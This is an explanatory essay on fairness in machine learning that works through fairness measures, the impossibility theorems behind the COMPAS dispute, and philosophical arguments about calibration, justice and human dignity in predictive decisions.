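# Fairness in Machine Learning, Justice and Human Dignity

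## Predictive decisions, fairness measures and the values at stake

Fairness in machine learning is a field that studies decisions people make with the help of statistical predictions. A tax authority chooses whom to audit, a judge whom to detain before trial, a bank whom to lend to. Each decision depends on something unknown about the person, such as whether a borrower will repay. A predictive decision system estimates that unknown from data on other people and uses the estimate to make or guide the decision. Since 2016, large numbers of researchers have tested such systems with fairness measures. These are statistical relations between predictions, outcomes and group membership, which researchers propose as tests of whether a system treats, say, men and women fairly. Philosophers and lawyers bring older ideas to the same decisions, above all justice and human dignity. How far the measures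 capture those ideas is disputed, partly on moral and partly on arithmetical grounds. The arithmetic comes first here because it limits what anyone can ask of a system.

### From past cases to a decision

A benefit office that wants to find overpaid claimants cannot investigate everyone, but it has files on past claimants whom its inspectors did investigate. Each file records the person's details (earnings, household size, changes of address) and what the inspectors found. A learning algorithm searches the files for patterns that link the details to the finding, and uses them to give any new claimant a score between 0 and 1. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, describe the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives, for every combination of details, the share of people with that combination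 who have the trait being predicted (here, overpayment). No office has enough files to fill in such a table, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of details, so the algorithm approximates it.

A score can also be much cruder. For example, the body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) serves as a diabetes score when a doctor treats everyone above 30 as at risk of the disease.

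The benefit office also needs a threshold, like that cutoff of 30, and flags everyone whose score lies above it. A lower threshold catches more overclaimers but flags more innocent people, so the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a needless investigation causes a loss of c and a missed overclaim causes a loss of m. For a claimant with score s, the expected loss is (1 − s) × c from flagging and s × m from not flagging, so flagging has the smaller expected loss whenever s exceeds c/(c + m). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. In criminal justice they are usually far from equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a paper on tools that predict reoffending, cites estimates that missing a future offender causes from 2.6 to upwards of 15 times the loss of wrongly flagging a harmless person. A ratio of 2.6 lowers the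 threshold to about 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers it to about 6%. At such thresholds, most of the people just above the line would never have reoffended. Data on past cases cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because the ratio is a judgement about how much different people's losses should count.

The decision comes last. A flag might trigger a letter, a home visit or an immediate stop to payments, or an official might see the score and decide for herself what to do.

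All this assumes that the decision does not change the outcome and that the recorded outcome is the trait that matters. The first assumption is safe for an overclaim that has already happened, but much less safe for a student who gets a tutor because a school predicts they will drop out. The second may not hold for court data, which record arrests, because a person can commit a crime without being arrested or be arrested without having committed one.

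Deleting sex or race from an office's files usually does little to prevent unfairness between groups. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and an algorithm that combines them can infer the deleted attribute with high accuracy.

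### Four possible results and four measures

Suppose the office applies its tool to two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In the first group, 500 people have overclaimed, and in the second, 200 have. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes, and the tool produces the following numbers for each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
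| True positives (TP): overclaimed, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN): overclaimed, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positives (FP): innocent, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): innocent, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

Whether this tool is fair depends on which of these numbers one divides by which.

Statistical parity requires the office to flag the same share of every group, where the share is (TP + FP) divided by the size of the group. Here it is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, so the tool fails. An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing who really had the trait, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. This practical advantage helps to explain the measure's place in legal and professional standards.

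Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. The false negative rate is FN/(TP + FN), the share of overclaimers whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), the share of innocent people whom it flags. The tool misses 20% of overclaimers in both groups, but it flags 100 of 500 innocent people in the first group (20%) and 40 of 800 in the second (5%). The tool fails this test as well, because an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the second.

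Reference works sometimes use the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged, which is a different quantity. In the example, this comes to 100/500 and 40/200, or 20% in each group, which hides the inequality between innocent claimants.

Equal predictive value, which many papers call predictive parity, requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same in each group. PPV is TP/(TP + FP), the share of everyone flagged who was flagged correctly. It is 400/500 in the first group and 160/200 in the second, which is 80% in both, so the tool satisfies this measure. An inspector who opens a flagged file has the same chance of finding an overclaim whichever group the claimant belongs to.

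Calibration within groups applies to the score before anyone sets a threshold. It requires that, among people with a score of s, the share who have the trait equals s in every group. For example, 70% of claimants with a score of 0.7 should have overclaimed in both groups. *Classification* notes that ordinary machine learning tends to produce this property even when nobody aims for it, provided the data reveal group membership directly or indirectly.

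Even when a score is calibrated in two groups, its predictive value can differ between them once a threshold is applied. For example, a calibrated score with a threshold of 0.5 might flag 100 people in each group. In the first group, 80 of them have a score of 0.9 and 20 have a score of 0.6, so 72 + 12 = 84 flags are correct. In the second, 20 have a score of 0.9 and 80 have a score of 0.6, so 18 + 48 = 66 are correct. The score is calibrated in both groups, but the predictive value differs by 18 percentage points. This difference is easy to miss, and the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2016) took calibration to imply equal predictive value, which the 2017 version corrects.

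Researchers have proposed dozens of further measures, most of them closely related to these. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort them into three families according to what must not depend on the group: the prediction itself (statistical parity), the prediction among people with the same true outcome (equalized odds), or the true outcome among people with the same prediction (calibration and related measures). Psychologists had already worked out criteria similar to several of these in the 1960s and 1970s, for school and employment tests.

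### Why the measures conflict

The benefit office could respond to the false positive rates of 20% and 5% by ordering its programmers to correct them. The definitions determine whether the programmers can do this without causing another problem. For a group of N people, p is the base rate and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of overclaimers whom the tool finds.

- The number of true positives is TP = TPR × p × N.
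- Since PPV = TP/(TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
- The number of innocent people is (1 − p) × N, and the false positive rate is FP divided by that number.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the first group this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the second 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group has overclaimed. The derivation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so redesigning the tool can't change this result. As long as base rates differ, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups and which finds the same share of overclaimers in each must flag different shares of the innocent.

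Suppose the office could buy a second tool that, in each group, finds 80% of overclaimers and wrongly flags 10% of innocent people. It would make 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones in the first group, and 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones in the second. The error rates would be equal, but the flags would no longer be equally reliable, since about 89% would be correct in the first group and 67% in the second.

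| | First tool, first group | First tool, second group | Second tool, first group | Second tool, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 45% | 24% |
| Overclaimers found (TPR) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent people flagged (FPR) | 20% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Flags that are right (PPV) | 80% | 80% | 89% | 67% |

Changing the first tool's threshold could not produce the second tool because, with any sensible score, a threshold that flags fewer innocent people also finds fewer overclaimers. The second tool flags half as many innocent people in the first group as the first tool does and still finds all 400 overclaimers, which takes better information about that group. An office that had only the first tool's yes/no output could equalize error rates only by making its predictions for the second group worse. For instance, it could cancel 4% of the flags in that group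 at random and flag a random 16% of the cleared claimants. The tool would still find 80% of overclaimers in the second group, but it would flag 20% of the innocent, as in the first group. The number of innocent people flagged in the second group would rise from 40 to 160, and nobody in the first group would be better off.

Two 2016 papers generalized this kind of arithmetic into theorems. Chouldechova's is the identity above: if base rates differ and predictive values are equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. It holds when the predictive value lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to a tool whose flags are all wrong or all right. A tool whose flags are all right has a false positive rate of zero in every group, but it can still miss overclaimers. If the office flagged only claimants who confessed, and half the overclaimers in each group did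 so, it would flag no innocent person and miss 50% of the overclaimers in each group, so its error rates would be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the trait, and equal average scores across groups for people who lack it. The last two extend equalized odds from flags to scores. All three conditions can hold together only if the data permit perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

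A short proof shows why. Calibration makes the average score of a group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of its members who have the trait and x the average of those who lack it. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect, with everyone who lacks the trait scoring 0 and everyone who has it scoring 1. The confession rule from the last example fails calibration, because calibration also covers the people whom the office clears. Of these, a third have overclaimed in the first group (250 of 750) and a ninth in the second (100 of 900).

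Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. They stress that this holds for any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts.

Statistical parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ and the tool does better than chance. The share of a group that a tool flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates, their shares differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). For the second tool, that is 0.3 × 0.7, the 21 points between 45% and 24%. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means the tool flags guilty and innocent people at the same rate, no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry,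 reach the same conclusion and recommend that auditors compare base rates before they insist on statistical parity. When base rates differ, a calibrated score cannot satisfy parity of average scores either, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

The theorems show that the fairness conditions cannot all be met perfectly, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, quantify the conflict. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they show that a weighted sum of the violations of Kleinberg's three conditions equals the score's mean squared error times a measure of how differently the groups are represented among people with and without the trait. (In the benefit example, the first group makes up 71% of overclaimers and 38% of the innocent, a difference of 33 points.) Kleinberg's theorem is the special case where the sum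 is zero. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while one that lowers accuracy increases the total and better prediction reduces it. However, violations in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that any particular person fares well. The theorem is also limited to yes/no outcomes, and Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a numerical outcome in which an imperfect prediction meets all the conditions despite unequal group averages. They also cite work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that a calibrated score can be used in a yes/no classifier with equal error rates, because calibration then applies to the score and equal error rates to the classifier.

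For most tools in use, someone still has to choose which fairness measure to prioritize. Some philosophers argue that a score must above all mean the same thing for every group, while others argue that people with equal claims must face equal risks of error.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal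 records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as a prediction of it. The results by race below cover the 7,214 people whom they could follow long enough, with the base rates as Chouldechova gives them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
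| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk label was about equally reliable for both races. The researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp also defended the tool, arguing that its scores were calibrated. Everyone had the figures roughly right, but given those base rates, the tool could not satisfy both sides' measures at once.

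Critics also complained that a cutoff of 4 was too low. Chouldechova found that the imbalance persists at a cutoff of 7, and that some imbalance, though not necessarily this one, must appear at any cutoff where the flags are equally reliable for both groups. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity separates the causes. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate of black defendants 1.63 times that of white defendants; the actual ratio was 1.91. The rest arose because, at the cutoff of 4, COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The slightly higher predictive value for black defendants partly offset this effect.

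Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in false positive rates affects people who would not reoffend. If a higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the difference between the two groups in the average penalty these people receive is that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If the label meant thirty extra days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about six more days, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. Where officials use the label to offer help, the inequality favors the group with the higher false positive rate.

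According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its argument, but it does change the predictive values. Combined with the published overall false positive and false negative rates, the corrected reoffending rate implies that about 52% of the higher-risk labels were right, rather than the 61% ProPublica reported.

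### Justice and dignity

Chouldechova, whose theorem did much to make the field mathematical, writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". One technical reason to agree is that every measure above depends only on the statistical relationships between predictions, outcomes and group membership. As *Classification* observes, a difference in acceptance rates may come from an official's spite or from a society that gave one group a worse start. Both are cause for concern, but they call for different remedies, and the statistics alone don't show which is the cause. Explaining what is wrong in either case requires concepts from moral and political philosophy.

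A Roman formula that philosophers still use defines justice as giving each person his due. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which determines a person's due by looking at how others fare, from non-comparative justice, which determines it from facts about that person alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of a pie. John's due depends on who else has a claim to the pie, unless someone has already promised him all of it. An innocent claimant in the first group can make the comparative complaint that she ran four times the risk of an innocent claimant in the second. She can also complain that the office should not have investigated her at all on such evidence, and this complaint is no weaker if the office treats the other group equally badly. The fairness measures address almost entirely comparative complaints. An office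 that flagged every claimant would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Calibration is a partial exception, since it requires scores to be accurate as well as equally accurate across groups.

A second distinction is between procedural and distributive justice. Procedural justice concerns how an institution reaches a decision, including whether the office let a claimant see the evidence and answer it. Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens are shared, including whether investigations, and the missed rent that may follow, are concentrated on people who are already poor. Philosophers call this kind of disadvantage structural injustice when it results from the ordinary working of institutions and social practices, whether or not any one person did wrong.

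The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which procedures and just outcomes can be related. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a just outcome and a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will be equal. In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but the procedure only tends to meet it. A criminal trial is the usual example, since even a well-run court sometimes convicts the innocent. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and any outcome of a fair procedure is just, as when a coin toss decides which team starts a game.

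A benefit check is like the trial because there is a fact about whether someone has overclaimed, and the tool gets it wrong for a known share of people. A lottery for investigations would be closer to the coin toss. However accurate a procedure is, it can still be unjust in itself, for instance if it gives people no adequate chance to put their case or makes them reveal things they find humiliating. Psychologists have found that people often care more about fair treatment by an institution than about the result.

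Human dignity is the equal worth of every person, which others must respect regardless of the person's merits, usefulness or predicted risk. Respecting it means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls this recognition respect, as distinct from the esteem people earn by doing something well. What dignity forbids is disputed in both the courts and philosophy, and on one view it requires that a human being make the decision. A claimant who appeals to dignity objects that the office treated her as a risk to be managed, and that nothing she could say about herself would have made a difference to it. She can make this objection while accepting that she has overclaimed, or that the office flagged her group and the other at the same rate.

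## The view that a score must mean the same for every group

If a tool cannot satisfy every fairness measure, the question is which ones fairness requires. In the philosophical debate, calibration within groups has kept the strongest claim. Hu (2024) acknowledges this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, despite criticizing the usual argument for calibration. Supporters of calibration see a score as evidence, and they hold that a fair score should carry the same evidential weight whichever group a person belongs to.

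Suppose that among claimants who score 0.7 on the benefit office's tool, 70% of those in the first group have overclaimed but only 40% of those in the second. An inspector who read the score as a 70% chance for everyone would investigate members of the second group on much weaker evidence. An inspector who knew about the problem would have to check each claimant's group before she could interpret the score. Either way, group membership would affect how the office treats people. Hu quotes Geoff Pleiss and other machine learning researchers, who made the second point about courts. They argued that scores that are not calibrated by race give judges an incentive to consider race when they read them.

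### A fair predictor that fails the other measures

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical measures and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. He finds a predictor that is clearly fair and checks which measures it violates, because fairness does not require a measure that a perfectly fair predictor can violate.

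In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the labeled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Room A ends up with 12 people whose coins have a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 0.125 chance. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. To keep the arithmetic simple, he assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

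| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Predictive value | 9/12 (75%) | 6/10 (60%) |
| Share predicted to get heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every measure in the table fails, and so do the others on Hedden's list, except calibration. They fail because room A is full of clear cases and room B is full of coins close to 0.5, which are hard for anyone to predict. Mistakes are therefore more common in room B, but a person with a 0.6 coin would have got the same prediction in either room. The incompatibility theorems cannot explain the failures, because the base rates are equal.

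Hedden adds that the argument does not depend on the coin example. If people with any calibrated score for reoffending are randomly assigned to two rooms, the same measures can fail even though no one is treated worse because of their room. This is true, though random assignment would rarely produce large gaps with thousands of people in each room. Hedden also acknowledges that race, unlike room assignment, has shaped people's lives and the details that go into the score. He therefore accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness. He claims only that a violation does not in itself amount to unfairness, and a single counterexample is enough to show that.

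The coin case is compatible with calibration being necessary, but doesn't show that it is. The positive argument for calibration is the one about evidence, and Hedden notes that this argument may support only a weaker condition, often called weak calibration. Weak calibration requires that people with the same score have the trait equally often in every group, but that share need not equal the score.

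### Equal treatment as equal risk of misclassification

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) starts from the rule that institutions must treat like cases alike. In ordinary hiring, two applicants are alike if they have the same qualities that help someone do the job well, such as education and experience. Gender is not such a quality, so an employer who uses it to choose between them breaks the rule. A statistical model, however, uses any feature that correlates with performance, whether or not it affects performance. For the model, two people are alike if they have the same predictive features, and gender can be one of these.

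Hinsch thinks that using only features with predictive relevance, as such a model does, is not enough to treat like cases alike, because the same features can predict well for one group and badly for another. He cites evidence that tests of cognitive ability are less predictive for women applicants than for men, which puts women at greater risk of being misjudged by the employer. He concludes that equal treatment in statistical scoring has to mean an equal risk of misclassification. A separate requirement is that the risk must not be unreasonably high for anyone.

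Two obvious measures of the risk of a wrongful flag are the false positive rate and the share of flagged people who are innocent (100% minus the predictive value). Hinsch objects to the false positive rate because it describes people already known to be innocent, whom nobody would need to score. Multiplying it by the share of innocent people gives a more usable figure, the chance that a claimant is both innocent and flagged. For the benefit office's first tool, this is 50% × 20% = 10% in the first group and 80% × 5% = 4% in the second. But these figures leave out the office's knowledge of whom the tool has flagged. Under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, an estimate of probability should use all the available information. A flagged claimant in either group has a 20% chance of being innocent.

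The principle settles what an inspector should believe about a flagged claimant, but it is less clear that it settles what is fair. Before the tool runs, there is no flag to consider, and the total evidence about an unknown claimant gives 10% or 4%. A claimant who knows that she is innocent has better evidence still, and her risk of a flag is 20% or 5%. Hinsch discusses a similar case, in which an airline passenger knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. Hinsch replies that the security staff don't know this, and that it would be unreasonable to demand that officials never act on what they have reason to expect when the person concerned has reason to expect something else. The passenger could accept this and still object to a screening rule that stops innocent people like him more often than others.

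In 2023 Hinsch himself still judged fairness by how often a model correctly recognises people who have the trait and people who lack it. These rates are equal across groups exactly when the error rates are. He now calls this a mistake, because equal recognition rates can result from unequal base rates and unequal reliability that happen to offset each other. The benefit office's second tool, for example, has the same error rates in both groups, but 11% of the people it flags in the first group are innocent, compared with 33% in the second. Unequal recognition rates, on the other hand, may reflect only unequal base rates. Hinsch concludes that recognition rates can't be interpreted without predictive values, whereas predictive values can be used on their own. He also worries that if several measures count as equally valid, companies will go "fairness shopping" and choose the one that suits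 their business.

### Scores or flags

Hinsch and Hedden can't both be right. Hinsch says a fair procedure must have equal predictive values across groups, at least within a tolerable range. Hedden considers a predictor fair because it treats everyone by their coin alone, even though its predictive values are 75% for one group and 60% for the other.

No coin in room B has a better than 0.6 chance of heads, so the predictor cannot raise the predictive value there above 60%. To equalize the predictive values, it would have to lower the one for room A, for instance by also predicting heads for about four of the people whose coins land heads one time in eight. This would make the predictions worse without helping anyone in room B.

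Hinsch could reply that models are fair or unfair only as part of a social practice, and that guessing how coins land is not one. But Hedden points out that one could attach payoffs to the predictions without making the case unfair. Hinsch's own appeal to total evidence also counts against him, because a label contains more information than a flag. Given the label, the risk that a prediction of heads is wrong is 25% for a 0.75 coin and 40% for a 0.6 coin, in either room. Averaging over everyone with a flag in a room loses that information.

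So Hinsch's requirement is the one to give up, at least as a strict condition of fairness. It still has some force where officials see only a label such as "high risk", because the label would then be stronger evidence about people in one group than in the other, which is the problem calibration is supposed to prevent. The obvious remedy is to show officials the score.

### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another measure, base-rate tracking, in 2022. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another have overclaimed, the average scores must be 30 points apart. The idea is that a tool may treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

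Any calibrated score passes this test, including the one in Hedden's coin case, because its average in each group equals the base rate. An uncalibrated score can also pass. Stewart and colleagues give an example with base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, in which everyone in the first group gets a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second gets 1/2. Both averages are too high by 1/6, so base-rate tracking holds and calibration fails. A variant of base-rate tracking that compares ratios instead of differences also fails here, since 5/6 is 1.25 times 2/3 and 1/2 is 1.5 times 1/3. Base-rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but it is still compatible with equalized odds only in the same two special cases as before.

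Scores can satisfy weak calibration and still fail base-rate tracking. Suppose that in both groups, 30% of people with a score of 0.9 reoffend and 20% of people with a score of 0.1 do. The scores mean the same for both groups, but they exaggerate the difference between high and low risk. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other get the high score, the groups' average scores differ by 48 percentage points, while their base rates differ by only 6. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a workshop paper, COMPAS satisfies weak calibration, but Eva considers weak calibration insufficient for fairness.

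Eva also thinks that a fair score can violate weak calibration. In his example, old drivers with good credit have a 2.5% risk of an accident and those with bad credit have a 5% risk, while young drivers have a 3.75% risk whatever their credit. The four groups are the same size. An insurer gives everyone with good credit a score of 5% and everyone with bad credit a score of 10%. Among people with a score of 5%, the old are safer than the young, and among those with a score of 10% they are more dangerous. Eva says these errors cancel out, so the score favors neither age group. Hu finds this unconvincing, because an old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and it doesn't help him that old drivers with bad credit get the same score as safer young ones. The insurer also scores young drivers by their credit, which doesn't predict their risk. Hu's criticism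 seems right, and it suggests using base-rate tracking to supplement weak calibration, not to replace it.

### Everyone belongs to many groups

Hu mainly disputes the usual reason for valuing calibration, which is that it makes a score mean the same for people from different groups. She leaves open whether calibration matters to fairness in some other way. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. In her example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people with a score of 8 have the outcome, and so do 80% of 20-year-olds with that score. But the figure is 67.5% for women with a score of 8, and 70% for 20-year-old white women with that score. It is unclear which figure Emily's score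 stands for, because a person's probability seems to depend on which group one puts her in, and there is no agreed way to choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Calibration for every possible group would remove the difficulty, but only a perfect predictor could achieve it. Among people with a score of 0.7, those who turn out to have the trait are themselves a group, and 0.7 is too low for that group because everyone in it has the trait. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration as a safeguard, but that without this knowledge, calibration by race doesn't guarantee that Emily's 8 means the same as anyone else's.

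One reply is to require calibration only for socially important groups. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that any list of such groups can be complete. The usual lists leave out the urban-rural divide, for example, but serious bias against rural people would still matter. He treats calibration for every group as an ideal that tools can approach but not reach, and compares it with the ideals behind other measures. Equalized odds for every possible group would require one score for everyone with the predicted trait and one score for everyone without it. A tool could meet that requirement by giving everyone the same score, or by scoring everyone with the trait lower than everyone without it. The ideal behind calibration, a correct prediction for each person, is more attractive.

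Another reply is that a fair score need only mean the same for groups, or for their average members. Hu answers that nobody is an average member, and that such a guarantee offers little to the person an official is judging. Multicalibration goes further by calibrating scores in many overlapping subgroups. Hu accepts that this can improve accuracy, but not that it solves the problem.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration makes any two people's scores comparable. It does not refute a weaker claim. If a score is calibrated by race, an official who knows only a person's score and race has no reason to adjust the score for race. Calibration would therefore have removed the incentive that worried Pleiss. Hu's argument also does not support rival measures, because they too rely on comparisons between groups, as she says herself.

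### The coarse score

A lender can satisfy calibration by discarding information. Suppose half the members of a group repay at a rate of 90% and half at a rate of 50%, and the lender gives all of them a score of 70%. The score is calibrated for the group because 70% of its members repay overall. If the lender requires a score of 75%, it refuses everyone, including the half who repay at a rate of 90%. A lender that wanted to exclude the group could do this on purpose.

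Hedden can reply that he never claimed calibration was sufficient, and he leaves room for other conditions, including ones about how an algorithm works inside. Hinsch has a more direct answer, because he also requires reasonable accuracy and tells officials to use all their evidence. Checking smaller groups would expose the trick too, since a score of 70% is too low for the half who repay at 90%, but an auditor could check them only with the details that the lender ignored.

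Equal predictive value is useful here, though it is not a strict requirement. Suppose a second group has the same mix of people, but the lender scores its members individually and refuses only the half who repay at a rate of 50%. Then 70% of the people it refuses in the first group would have repaid, compared with 50% in the second. From this gap, an auditor would notice a problem that calibration misses. The coin case shows that such a gap can also be innocent, so the auditor would still have to find out what caused it.

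### People and coins

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that Hedden's example has little to do with machine learning. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A model has to estimate a defendant's risk from the records of other people, because nobody can release her a thousand times. They consider this difference morally important, so measures that fairness does not require for coins may still be necessary when officials judge people by data about others. In a summary with the same title, co-author Hertweck (2023) writes that it remains undetermined whether the measures are necessary for such systems.

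Hedden's second version of the case, with real people in random rooms, partly answers this objection. Even if the scores come from other people's records, the room makes no difference to how the algorithm treats anyone. But that version assumes that each score equals the person's real probability, which data about other people cannot guarantee. A model gives each defendant an average over people who resemble her in the recorded details, and that average may be much cruder for one group than for another, as with the lender's score of 70%. The objection therefore shows that the coin case leaves out the stage at which real systems are most likely to go wrong, though it does not show that any of the rejected measures is necessary.

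### Films, parole and job applications

Whether calibration matters may also depend on what people do with a score. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, compare two cases. In the first, Ann and Bob use a service that scores films by the chance that they will enjoy them. A film they like is worth +1, a film they dislike is worth −1 and not watching is worth 0, so each should watch whenever the chance is above 50%. If every chance from 0% to 100% is equally common, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. Bob's scores are not calibrated. If they were always 20 percentage points too high, for example, he would also watch films he had only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, and his average gain would fall to 0.21. If the service treats all men this way, it discriminates against them.

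Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Men and women might make the same number of bad film choices, but if men's had a 10% chance of success and women's had a 40% chance, men would lose 0.8 on average per bad choice and women only 0.2.

In the second case, a judge deciding on parole sees only "high risk" or "low risk". The threshold between the labels differs for men and women so that error rates are equal. Since base rates differ, the labels are not equally reliable for both sexes. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not reoffend then face the same expected harm, so by Loi and Heitz's definition nobody suffers discrimination, although the labels are not calibrated.

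This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The score behind the labels can be perfectly calibrated, so someone who requires calibration only of scores can accept the judge's practice. Loi and Heitz answer that the label is what affects the prisoners, and that a single threshold on an uncalibrated score could also produce equal error rates. Their result also depends on averaging only over people who would not reoffend. If half of the men and 80% of the women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 10% of these people in each group in prison, the error harms 5% of all men and 8% of all women. Whether that leaves women worse off as a group is open to argument.

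Loi and Heitz take their definition of discrimination from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who has his own argument against requiring calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past sexism kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified.

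Researchers usually test for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers identical applications under men's and women's names. Here the name would make no difference, and most people would say the committee is unbiased. Yet its approval means something very different for men and for women. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no good reason why this would be unfair in sentencing if it is fair in hiring. It can't matter that a machine is involved, for instance, because a committee and an algorithm might reach the same verdicts. He also points out that if the committee gave men extra points, its approvals could still be more reliable for men. It would be strange if men could then complain of bias against them.

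He is confident that hiring and sentencing need the same standard, but less sure which one. In the later journal version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he limits his claim to miscalibration that results from different base rates, and accepts that miscalibration may be a good sign of unfairness.

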